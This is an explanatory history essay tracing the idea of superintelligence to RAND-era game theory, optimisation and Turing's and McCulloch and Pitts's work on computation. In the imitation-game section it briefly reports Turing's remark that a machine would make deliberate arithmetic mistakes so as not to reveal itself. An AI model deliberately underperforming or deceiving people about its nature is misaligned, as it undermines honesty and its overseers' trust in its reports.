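# The Cold War and Computing Origins of the Idea of Superintelligence

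## What does it mean to trace superintelligence to the 1950s?

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. People who use the word usually mean a future machine, though the definition doesn't require one. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early version of the definition, which required an intellect to be far ahead of even the cleverest people at almost everything, in social skills and general wisdom as well as in creative scientific work. He left open whether it would be conscious and what it would be made of, allowing for both a digital computer and cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time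 conversation.

Some people reject that exclusion. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence is collective and has existed for thousands of years. By his definition, it makes little sense to look for its origin in the 1950s. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition either. It usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, but Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions ranging from human-level ability to a new form of transhuman life. The idea that may have a Cold War history is Bostrom's narrower one, a single intellect that is far better than people in nearly every field.

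One account traces the idea of superintelligence to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that advised the US Air Force after the Second World War. According to this account, RAND taught people to think of intelligence as calculation, which let them imagine a machine with more of it than a person.

### Two senses of calculation

"Calculation" covers both computation and optimisation. Computation is the step-by-step transformation of symbols by fixed rules. For example, a clerk can do long division correctly without knowing what the figures stand for. Optimisation is choosing the action that scores best on a stated measure of value. If *A* is the set of available actions and *U* gives each action a score, then an action *a\** in *A* is optimal if *U(a\*)* ≥ *U(a)* for every *a* in *A*.

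That formula doesn't give a method for finding *a\**. For example, a chess position may have a best move that no existing machine could find by checking every continuation. Computation without optimisation is even more common. A payroll program follows rules without comparing courses of action.

An early RAND study shows why the difference matters. A team under the mathematician Edwin Paxson compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs for an attack on the Soviet Union, looking for the most damage per dollar. The historian David Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, calls the result a debacle. The analysis favoured a huge fleet of cheap, old-fashioned bombers and ignored how little fissile material the United States had for their bombs. The computation was advanced for its time. The problems were the team's choice of what to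 maximise and its assumptions, and a faster computer would not have fixed either.

Historians often treat the two senses together as "Cold War rationality", the post-war ideal of reason as formal rules that anyone could apply without personal judgement. The phrase comes from *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, a book by Paul Erickson and several co-authors. Wesleyan University's *Erickson Co-Authors Book on Rationality during the Cold War* (2014) sums up the ideal as "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical". The first adjective concerns optimisation and the last two concern computation. This is a fair description of an outlook that had merged the two, but they had separate origins. Computation in its modern sense came from the mathematical logic of the 1930s, while RAND's kind of optimisation came largely from economics and from wartime operations research, the use of mathematics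 to plan military operations. RAND could therefore have been the source of one but not the other.

### RAND

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on military problems after the war. On 1 October 1945 he met Donald Douglas of the Douglas Aircraft Company and three others at Hamilton Field in California to set up Project RAND, short for "research and development". Willis Ware's *RAND and the Information Evolution* (2008) records that the project started work that December and spent $640 in its first month. Its first report, in May 1946, was a design for an artificial satellite.

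Douglas's managers came to worry that they would lose aircraft contracts by housing the Air Force's advisers, and on 14 May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation with help from a Ford Foundation loan. RAND's founding year therefore depends on which event counts as the founding. *RAND Corporation*, by INFORMS, begins the history in December 1945, while RAND's *Our History* begins it with the 1946 contract.

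The Air Force was RAND's main client until the early 1960s, and Hounshell describes RAND as an almost "pure Cold War" institution. Its researchers, though, liked to call it a university without students. Prasad and Schneider report in *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* that Air Force contracts made up 56% of RAND's work in the 1950s and work for other sponsors 7%, which left more than a third for research that its staff chose.

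Mathematics was a smaller part of RAND than its reputation suggests. In the first half of 1949, according to Hounshell, the Missiles Department received 29% of the research budget, Electronics 20%, Aircraft 13%, Mathematics 12%, Social Science 11%, Nuclear Physics 9% and Economics 6%. The three departments that matter most to the history of ideas (Mathematics, Social Science and Economics) together received as much as Missiles. All three grew out of the Evaluation of Military Worth Section, whose job was to find a general theory of what makes one military option worth more than another.

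Accounts differ on how social scientists came to RAND. Prasad and Schneider credit John Williams, the mathematician who ran the Mathematics Department, with persuading the Air Force that RAND needed them. Hounshell knew this story but found no direct evidence for it, and the Military Worth Section appears from the record to have had social scientists from the start. Williams certainly recruited widely. The strategist Bernard Brodie, the economist Charles Hitch and the anthropologist Margaret Mead all attended his invitation-only conference in New York in 1947. RAND also paid the mathematician John von Neumann $200 a month, then an average salary, for the thinking he did while shaving.

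Computing at RAND began as a section of the mathematics division that ran calculations for other departments and did its own research. RAND soon wanted more computing power than it could buy, so it built the JOHNNIAC, a machine based on von Neumann's general design and named after him. RAND lists it under 1948 in a timeline of its achievements, but engineers were still working on it in 1952. The National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2015) recounts that the project leader broke his leg skiing that year, and RAND, realising how much depended on one man, hired Ware as a backup.

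### O'Sullivan's account and its four claims

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, briefly tells the RAND story in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. He traces superintelligence, as the dominant story about AI, to a "peculiar marriage of Cold War strategy and computational theory" in the 1950s. His few paragraphs of history contain four logically independent claims.

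O'Sullivan calls RAND the "conceptual nursery" for thinking about intelligence as pure calculation, divorced from culture or politics. A nursery is where things grow, so the claim can hold even if the idea began elsewhere, but it needs evidence that people at RAND treated intelligence this way and developed the idea further. "Divorced from culture or politics" is harder to defend, since RAND in 1949 spent nearly as much on social science as on mathematics. Still, one of the books its staff most admired, Nathan Leites's *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), reduced Soviet politics to a list of rules. RAND often studied politics by trying to make it calculable, and O'Sullivan may have meant something like that.

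He also claims that the early AI pioneers inherited this framework, and his example is Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its typed conversation could pass for a person's. Turing is an awkward example because he published his theory of computation in 1936, a decade before Project RAND had a contract, and was working in Manchester when he proposed the test in 1950. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, are much better examples because Newell was on RAND's staff and Simon was a consultant there.

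O'Sullivan traces the argument for runaway improvement, in which machines design better machines, to von Neumann, and says the British mathematician I. J. Good refined it in the 1960s under the name "intelligence explosion". The evidence for von Neumann's part is a recollection that his friend Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958, after von Neumann's death, so the attribution depends heavily on Ulam's exact words. Saying that Good "refined" the argument also implies that he started from von Neumann's idea, which would need separate proof. Nor can von Neumann's ideas automatically be credited to RAND. He advised RAND, but his post was at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and he had several other military clients.

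Finally, O'Sullivan says that later authors built on these earlier ideas, first Eliezer Yudkowsky and his Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), then Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This should be the easiest claim to check, because these authors cited their sources. O'Sullivan also argues that talk of superintelligence serves the companies building AI, but the history alone is not enough to establish whether that is true.

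### How to tell influence from resemblance

Two ideas can look alike because one came from the other, because both came from a third, or because two people with similar problems independently reached similar answers. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish these cases.

The most obvious link between military research and AI is the people who worked in both. Newell joined RAND in 1950, Simon became a consultant there in 1952, and the two met through a RAND laboratory that simulated an air-defence centre. Hounshell documents this connection well. But Simon had long been interested in how people make decisions before he arrived, so his presence there doesn't show which of his ideas he got from RAND and which he brought with him.

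Citations show the direction of influence, since an author can only cite what already exists. Hounshell points to the bibliography of *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 survey of game theory (the mathematics of choice among opponents) by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, as evidence of how far the field relied on RAND. Reprints provide similar evidence. By RAND's own count, six of the 20 chapters in the first scholarly book on AI, published in 1963, had already appeared as RAND reports. That is a large share for one institution, though the other 14 chapters came from other sources. Citations miss a good deal of influence, because people forget to cite and often could not cite classified work.

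Military funding is harder to interpret, because it doesn't by itself show that the military shaped what AI researchers thought. Hounshell cites James Fleck's estimate that the Air Force and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency supplied 75% of AI funding between 1954 and 1964. Historians of physics have debated a similar case. Paul Forman argued in 1985 that military funding had changed the content of research in quantum electronics, and Stuart Leslie later extended the thesis in a book on MIT and Stanford. Two reviewers, Roger Geiger and Daniel Kevles, replied that Leslie had shown that the universities grew rich, but not that their science had left the path it would have taken anyway. The same objection applies to AI. Moreover, the Rockefeller Foundation funded the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which fixed the field's name.

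I think the most telling evidence is borrowed formalism, where a mathematical object reappears in a new place by a route that can be traced.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's work on social choice can be traced unusually clearly to a question asked at RAND. Olaf Helmer, a philosopher in RAND's mathematics group, told Arrow that game theory requires each player to have a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and asked in what sense the United States could have one. Arrow replied that the economist Abram Bergson had already written on this kind of problem, and Helmer asked Arrow to write an exposition. It became a RAND memorandum in July 1949, then Arrow's doctoral thesis, and in 1951 the book *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

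The first rule of Bolshevik conduct in Leites's book on the Politburo is that any action is compulsory if it maximises the Party's power and forbidden if it does not. The rule resembles the behaviour described in recent warnings about machines that pursue a single goal at all costs, but nobody has yet found a citation, a go-between or a shared piece of mathematics to show that one influenced the other.

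### A timeline, 1936 to 1967

Dates alone can rule out some claims of influence. Three of the founding texts, from 1936, 1943 and 1944, predate RAND, so RAND could not have influenced them.

| Year | People and places | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Alan Turing, Cambridge | Describes an abstract machine that can carry out any step-by-step calculation |
| 1943 | Warren McCulloch, neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, logician, Chicago | Model nerve cells as elements of a logical system |
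| 1944 | John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, Princeton | Publish *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* |
| 1946 | John Williams, Olaf Helmer and Edwin Paxson, Santa Monica | Bring wartime applied mathematics to Project RAND |
| 1948 | Norbert Wiener, mathematician, MIT | Publishes *Cybernetics*, on control and communication in animals and machines |
| 1950 | Turing, Manchester; Claude Shannon, Bell Laboratories | Turing proposes his test; Shannon explains how to program a computer for chess |
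| 1952 | Herbert Simon, Carnegie Institute of Technology, Pittsburgh | Becomes a consultant to RAND, where Allen Newell already works |
| 1954 | Albert Wohlstetter, RAND | Leads a study showing that American bomber bases are open to surprise attack |
| 1956 | John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Shannon, Dartmouth College | Organise the summer project on "artificial intelligence"; Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw already have a program that proves theorems in logic |
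| 1958 | Stanislaw Ulam, mathematician | Publishes his recollection of von Neumann on the "singularity" |
| 1959 | Arthur Samuel, IBM | Reports on a draughts program that improves through learning |
| 1960 | Herman Kahn, RAND; Thomas Schelling, economist; Wiener | Kahn publishes *On Thermonuclear War* and Schelling *The Strategy of Conflict*; Wiener warns about machines that pursue goals their makers have stated badly |
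| 1964 | Helmer and Theodore Gordon, RAND; Anatol Rapoport, University of Michigan | Helmer and Gordon publish long-range forecasts by panels of experts; Rapoport attacks strategic reasoning in *Strategy and Conscience* |
| 1965 | I. J. Good, Britain; Hubert Dreyfus, philosopher | Good publishes his paper on the "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person; Dreyfus criticises AI in a paper for RAND |
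| 1967 | Minsky, MIT | Predicts that a generation will be enough to solve most of the problem of creating AI |

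## How did strategists at RAND turn rational choice into calculation?

RAND's mathematicians started from a theorem that von Neumann published in 1928 about zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. He proved that every such game between two players with a finite number of options has a solution that neither player can improve on.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose an attacker can strike target A, worth 3, or target B, worth 1. The defender can guard only one of them, and an attack on a guarded target gains nothing. The table gives the attacker's gain, which is also the defender's loss.

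| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes A | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker strikes B | 1 | 0 |

Striking A looks best, but a defender who expects that will guard A. An attacker who expects a guard at A will strike B, a defender who expects that will guard B, and the reasoning never reaches a final choice. An attacker who always makes the same choice gets 0 against a defender who notices.

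The solution is to choose at random, with the right odds. If the attacker strikes A with probability *p*, the average gain is 1 − *p* when the defender guards A and 3*p* when the defender guards B. The attacker can count only on the smaller of these, which is largest when they are equal. That happens at *p* = 1/4, so the attacker should strike A one time in four, for an average gain of 3/4. A defender who guards A with probability *q* loses 3(1 − *q*) on average to attacks on A and *q* to attacks on B. The defender does best when these are equal, at *q* = 3/4, where the average loss is also 3/4.

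The two answers agree, and von Neumann proved that they always do. If *E*(*p*, *q*) is the attacker's average gain, then

max over *p* of min over *q* of *E*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *E*(*p*, *q*).

This common number, here 3/4, is called the value of the game. Minimax is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, and chess programs later adapted it.

Surprisingly, the attacker's best strategy is to strike the less valuable target most of the time, because the defender mostly guards the other one. If A were worth 9, the attacker should strike it even less often, one time in ten, and the value of the game would rise only to 0.9.

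Norman Dalkey, a RAND researcher, looked back on the early enthusiasm in a talk at a Washington meeting on military simulations. In *Games and Simulations*, Dalkey (1964) explained that a commander who played minimax could announce his strategy in advance without putting himself at a disadvantage, and could only gain if the enemy made a mistake. (He could announce the odds, but not the result of the draw.) The second point is too generous for the bombing game, because a strategy that protects against a clever opponent may not exploit a foolish one. If the defender guards B every time, an attacker who sticks to the one-in-four rule still averages 3/4, while one who spots the mistake can strike A and gain 3 every time.

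### Where the numbers come from

The table assumes that someone has already decided what the targets are worth. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a justification for using such numbers, and they added the proof in the second edition of 1947. It concerns a person choosing among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The version in modern textbooks has four axioms:

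- The person can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Anyone who prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N* also prefers *L* to *N*.
- If *M* lies between *L* and *N* in preference, some gamble between *L* and *N* is exactly as good as *M*.
- A preference for *L* over *M* survives when the person mixes both with the same chance of the same third lottery.

A person who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Each outcome *x* has a number *u*(*x*), its utility, and the person prefers the lottery with the larger sum of *u*(*x*) multiplied by the probability of *x*. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. One can measure them by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. If the person is indifferent between getting some outcome for sure and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best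 outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome has utility 0.7.

The axioms require only that a person's preferences be consistent. Someone who wants peace and someone who wants war can both satisfy them, so the theorem can't show which goals are rational. It also doesn't show that anyone calculates before choosing, because the utilities describe preferences the person already has.

It also applies to only one person at a time, which is why Helmer had asked in what sense the United States could have a utility function. In response, Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person's ranking always prevails.

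Experimenters soon tested whether people obey the axioms. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) describes a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller, one of RAND's early consultants, and Philip Nogee. They offered people gambles for real money, worked out each person's utilities and used them to predict later choices. The predictions were in the right direction but less accurate than the experimenters had hoped.

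The French economist Maurice Allais found a sharper problem in 1953. He asked people to choose between 100 million francs for certain (A) and a gamble (B) with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He then asked them to choose between an 11% chance of 100 million (C) and a 10% chance of 500 million (D). Many chose A and D. But if *u*(0) = 0, preferring A to B means that *u*(100) > 0.1*u*(500) + 0.89*u*(100), and so 0.11*u*(100) > 0.1*u*(500), which is a preference for C over D. No set of utilities fits both choices. Allais's questions were hypothetical, but Roth notes that later experimenters got the same pattern with smaller amounts of real money. The theorem is still valid mathematics, and one can still defend it as advice, but it doesn't describe how people actually choose.

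### From depth charges to nuclear war

Wartime operations research had used records of real fighting. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes British air attacks on German submarines in 1941. Coastal Command set its depth charges to explode at 100 feet because an average submarine had time to dive that far after sighting an aircraft. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues pointed out that pilots could no longer locate a submarine at that depth. They could hit only submarines they caught near the surface. Setting the charges at 25 feet worked so well that captured crews thought the British had a new explosive.

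When RAND's Military Worth Section met its consultants in December 1946, nobody had records of a nuclear war to study. The Princeton mathematician Samuel Wilks wanted to rely on hard data, such as the numbers of weapons and their physical effects, while Helmer wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty. Hounshell reports that the group ended up closer to Helmer's view.

One real mathematical advance from this work was the simplex method for linear programming, developed by George Dantzig, who advised the Air Force and consulted for RAND. In a linear programming problem, a planner maximises a weighted sum, such as total tonnage delivered, subject to limits on aircraft, fuel and other resources. The plans that satisfy these limits form a many-sided region, and if a best plan exists, at least one lies at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner until no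 neighbour is better.

Richard Bellman, who left a tenured post at Stanford for RAND in 1952, worked on decisions that come in sequence. The central equation of his dynamic programming is

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s′*)],

where *s* is the present situation, *r* the immediate reward for action *a*, and *s′* the situation that follows. A planner can solve it backwards from the end without comparing every possible sequence. Dantzig and Bellman had produced practical ways of finding a best action.

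Game theory worked well on duels. In a simple duel, two aircraft approach each other with one missile each. The chance of a hit rises as the range shrinks, and each pilot can see the other fire. If a pilot's chance of hitting is *P*₁ and the opponent's is *P*₂, a pilot who fires now wins with probability *P*₁. A pilot who lets the opponent fire first survives with probability 1 − *P*₂ and can then close in for a certain hit. Both should therefore fire when *P*₁ + *P*₂ = 1, which for equally good missiles means a 50% chance of hitting. Dalkey lists several solved duels over the timing of missile fire, along with a game of attack and defence from 1950. RAND also simulated a theatre air war on an analogue computer and then on an IBM 701, before its mathematicians solved a simplified version analytically.

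With systems analysis, RAND tried to optimise much larger things, such as a whole bombing campaign. After Paxson's bomber study failed, the staff worried about what they called the specification problem, the difficulty of saying what a study should maximise and whether an optimum existed. A second large study, on air defence, failed in 1951. RAND then gave up on a general theory of air warfare, and Charles Hitch, head of its Economics Department, argued for "suboptimization", which meant taking on smaller problems with clearer measures of success.

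Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases, finished in 1954, was one of these. The Strategic Air Command had 32 bases in Europe and Asia. Prasad and Schneider explain that the command's radar could not detect low-flying Soviet bombers, so a surprise attack might destroy the American force on the ground, and with it the threat of retaliation. Wohlstetter's team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States, spread over several sites. The Air Force's leaders accepted the recommendation over the objections of General Curtis LeMay, who ran the command. In 1961 Robert McNamara took several RAND analysts with him to the Defense Department, and in 1965 President Johnson ordered nearly all executive agencies to adopt the analysts' budgeting system.

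### The prisoner's dilemma

A nuclear war is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose. The mathematician John Nash had proposed a different solution for such games. In a Nash equilibrium, as it is now called, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at RAND tested this solution with the game below. Payoffs are in cents, with Row's first. The labels "cooperate" and "defect" came later.

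| | Column defects | Column cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| Row defects | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. That gives Row 0 and Column ½, but if both cooperated, Row would get ½ and Column would get 1.

Two colleagues played the game 100 times, communicating only through their moves. The economist Armen Alchian played Row, and John Williams, head of the Mathematics Department, played Column. At equilibrium, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. With full cooperation, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. By Roth's account, they earned 40 cents and 65 cents.

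Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Together with the earnings, these counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14, while Alchian defected alone in 18 and Williams in 8. They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Then Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100. Williams, who later wrote a popular primer on game theory, called Alchian a "stinker" in his notes.

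Later in 1950 the mathematician Albert Tucker explained the game to psychologists at Stanford with a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, no matter what the other does. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

Nash thought that Flood and Dresher had misread the experiment, because the 100 rounds were one long game in which each player could respond to what the other had done. A player could, for example, cooperate until the other defected and then defect forever. If both players adopt this strategy, the result is very close to an equilibrium, and it is exactly an equilibrium if neither knows when the game will end. With a known last round, strict logic still requires defection throughout. Both players will defect in round 100, so neither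 has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Nash doubted that anyone could reason through so many steps, an early hint of what Simon would call bounded rationality. He was still surprised at how little the players had earned. "One would have thought them more rational," he wrote. Flood and Dresher published his comments but kept their view that people tend to split the difference.

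Nash was right about the experiment, because one pair of players in one repeated game can't show how people would play it once. *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Lave 1960), a RAND paper, found that later experiments measured different levels of cooperation, apparently because their methods differed.

The game poses a problem for the theory regardless of how people actually played it, because two players can each follow the rule for rational choice correctly and end up with a result that neither wants. In the bombing example, the cautious strategy also gave each side the best result it could expect against a competent opponent. In this game, caution guarantees Row 0 and Column ½, but both would do better if both took the risk.

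Dalkey described a similar problem in nuclear strategy. Each side can aim at the other's weapons or at its cities. If both aim at weapons, they come out about even, but a side that aims at cities destroys the other whatever the other does. Aiming at cities is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so both sides aim at cities and both are destroyed. This is a weak prisoner's dilemma by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definitions.

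Dalkey then assumed instead that each side would care more and more about further damage to itself as it approached catastrophe. The new game had a stable solution in which each side aimed 37.5% of its force at weapons and neither suffered catastrophic damage. Changing one assumption about what governments value had changed the prediction from mutual destruction to a limited war. Dalkey admitted that his version was probably a vast oversimplification, and he could not determine which version was right by proving a theorem.

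### Cold War rationality and its doubters

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, by Erickson and colleagues, sets this work in a longer history. Enlightenment philosophers had treated judgement as part of reason, and by the nineteenth century people regarded mechanical calculation as work for clerks. After 1945, the book argues, many American social scientists instead made mechanical rules the ideal of reason, partly because they feared what a frightened leader might do in a nuclear crisis. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the book's main examples. The book also describes a great deal of disagreement about what the rules should be.

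Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, makes a stronger claim in *Machine Dreams* (2002). He argues that the computer and military money together remade economics, so that economists came to see a person as a processor of information. He treats von Neumann as the central figure, and RAND as one of the main channels for this influence, along with the Cowles Commission, an economics research group in Chicago.

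RAND had firm institutional links to economics. Hounshell records that it engaged the Cowles Commission in 1949 to study the allocation of resources, and that many economists worked with both. But economics influenced RAND at least as much as RAND influenced economics. Economists had described individuals as maximising something long before 1946, and Daniel Bernoulli wrote about utility and gambling in 1738. Mirowski makes a stronger case about what happened to these ideas after the war than about where they came from.

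Many people at RAND also lost confidence in game theory. "For our purposes, Game Theory has been quite disappointing," Hitch said. Dalkey recalled that the early enthusiasm had "died down rather quickly", for two reasons. Games in which each side both attacked and defended were too hard to solve even with the best computers. For games that were not zero-sum, the available solutions usually required some cooperation, which seemed out of place in a war. Dalkey thought the pessimism premature. He proposed solving very simple games and testing the answers in detailed simulations, and reported that one program had worked through about 25,000 pairs of strategies in two minutes.

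Hitch's disappointment with game theory is weaker evidence against the historians than it first appears, because his department went on calculating costs and benefits with the methods of Dantzig and Bellman. Burton Klein's doubts went further. He led a group of RAND economists who studied how weapons had been developed, and he concluded that technical progress was too unpredictable to plan in detail. Bernard Brodie also reached his most important conclusion without optimising anything. In 1952, after he and three colleagues had estimated that 55 hydrogen bombs could kill 35 million people in Soviet cities, he called an exchange of such weapons "national suicide" and decided that no national aim could justify it.

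Thomas Schelling, who worked at RAND for a time in the late 1950s, found a gap in game theory. In one of the problems that Roth reprints, two people must divide $100 without communicating. Each writes down a claim, and they get what they claimed only if the total is no more than $100. In whole cents there are 10,001 ways to divide the money exactly, and all are equilibria. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer $50 each to $83.17 and $16.83. People can still agree, because an equal split stands out and each expects the other to notice it. What stands out depends on the players' shared habits and experiences, which a table of payoffs does not include. Schelling still did not want to abandon game theory, and one part of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980) is titled "A Reorientation of Game Theory".

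RAND's contribution up to this point was to optimisation. *Introduction to the Theory of Games* (McKinsey, 1952), a RAND textbook, took the basic problem to be how each agent should maximise expected gain, and RAND's staff used computers to help solve it. They could do this work without believing that thinking is computation. A minimax solution starts from a finished table, and people at RAND still had to think of the strategies and decide what each outcome was worth. O'Sullivan's phrase about intelligence as pure calculation therefore fits RAND's work on choice much better than anything it had yet done on thought in general.

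## How did the theory of computing make thought look mechanical?

The idea that thought might be computation came from mathematical logic. The German mathematician David Hilbert wanted a definite method for deciding whether any given formula of logic has a proof. In 1936 Alan Turing, then at Cambridge, showed that no such method exists. To do that he first had to say exactly what counts as a definite method, and he defined it as one that a certain kind of machine could carry out.

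### A machine with a tape

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), compared a person working out a number on paper to a machine that can be in only a finite number of conditions. He justified the limit on the grounds that human memory is limited too. Instead of paper, the machine has a tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. Its condition and the symbol on the scanned square together determine what it does next. It can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition.

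Turing's first example starts in condition 1 on a blank tape and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever.

| Condition | Square scanned | Print | Move | Next condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | nothing | right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | 1 | right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | nothing | right | 1 |

The machine leaves every second square empty, and more complicated machines use these squares for rough notes. Longer tables can copy, compare and erase whole strings of symbols, and Turing argued that such steps cover everything a person does when computing a number. He could not prove this, because nobody had a mathematical definition of what a person can do by following a method. But the American logician Alonzo Church had just published a very different definition of computability, and Turing outlined a proof that it was equivalent to his own.

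### One machine for every table

Such a table is itself a string of symbols, so one machine can work on another's table. Turing wrote condition 1 as DA, condition 2 as DAA and so on. A blank became D, the digit 0 became DC and a move to the right became R. The first line of the table above is then DADDCRDAA. Replacing the letters with digits, and adding a 7 to mark the end of the line, gives 3133253117. Doing the same for every line turns the whole machine into a single 47-digit number.

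Turing then described a universal machine, which starts with another machine's coded table on its tape and keeps a record there of that machine's tape and condition. At each step it finds the line of the table that applies to the current condition and symbol, then writes out the updated record. It therefore prints the same digits as the machine it is copying. Someone can give it a new task by changing what is on the tape, without altering the machine.

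This suggests an argument about minds. If a person can do a task by following fixed rules, those rules can be written as a table, and the universal machine can follow any table. One device could therefore do every mental task that anyone can state as rules. The argument doesn't account for how much time and tape the device would need, or show that people think by following rules that anyone could state. The paper also proved a limit on such machines by showing that no general process can determine, for every machine, whether it will print digits forever.

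*Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers* describes the machines of Turing's 1936 work as a purely mathematical notion, not designs for real machines. Turing did not design an electronic computer until 1945, at the National Physical Laboratory near London. By then he was already suggesting that computers would play "very good chess", according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*.

### Nerve cells as logic

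The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, both in Chicago, started from the brain. A nerve cell either fires or doesn't, just as a statement is either true or false. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) used this similarity to describe networks of nerve cells in the notation of logic. They assumed that a cell fires when enough of its incoming connections are active at about the same time, unless an inhibitory connection is also active. They also assumed that the only significant delay occurs at the connections, and that the connections never change.

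In modern notation, a cell with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, fires one step later if *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ *θ*, where *θ* is the cell's threshold. Each input equals 1 if it is active and 0 if not.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Sum | Fires if *θ* = 2? | Fires if *θ* = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes |

With a threshold of 2 the cell computes AND, and with a threshold of 1 it computes OR. If *x*₂ is inhibitory instead, the cell can compute "*x*₁ and not *x*₂". Networks of these cells can express any combination of AND, OR and NOT, as long as the result is false when every input is silent. (A plain "not *x*₁" therefore needs an extra cell that fires all the time.)

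The paper's example is an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. McCulloch and Pitts designed a network in which the "heat" cell fires if the skin's heat receptor fired one step ago, or if its cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" cell fires only if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. The network produces the illusion, but it also predicts a flash of heat when someone removes a cold object that has stayed on the skin for longer, which was not part of the effect they set out to explain.

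McCulloch and Pitts were cautious about applying such networks to real brains. To handle learning, they substituted an imaginary network with fixed connections that behaves the same way, and wrote that neither of them considered this equivalence "a factual explanation". They had shown that very simple cells can carry out logic, but whether the brain works this way was a question for physiology. Even so, as Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, historians and scientists often treat their paper as a landmark of cybernetics and a foundation of cognitive science. I. J. Good later looked to neural networks as a route to his ultraintelligent machine.

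### The imitation game

By 1950 Turing was at the University of Manchester, which had a working computer. He opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and immediately replaced it. He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which would be absurd.

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman sit in a separate room from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The interrogator can ask about almost anything but can't see or hear the players, so the game tests only their intellectual abilities.

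Turing allowed only digital computers to play his imitation game. Because any digital computer with enough storage can be programmed to imitate any other, he could reduce the question to whether one computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, could play well. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

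One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

### Hartree and the child machine

Turing's interest in machines that learn grew alongside a dispute with Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and computer pioneer. In November 1946 Hartree wrote to The Times to object to the phrase "electronic brain", arguing that these machines do only what their operators instruct. Bernardo Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?* (2021), recounts that a newspaper interviewed both men that month. Turing predicted that in perhaps 30 years it would be as easy to ask a machine a question as to ask a man. Hartree said that the fashion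 for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism".

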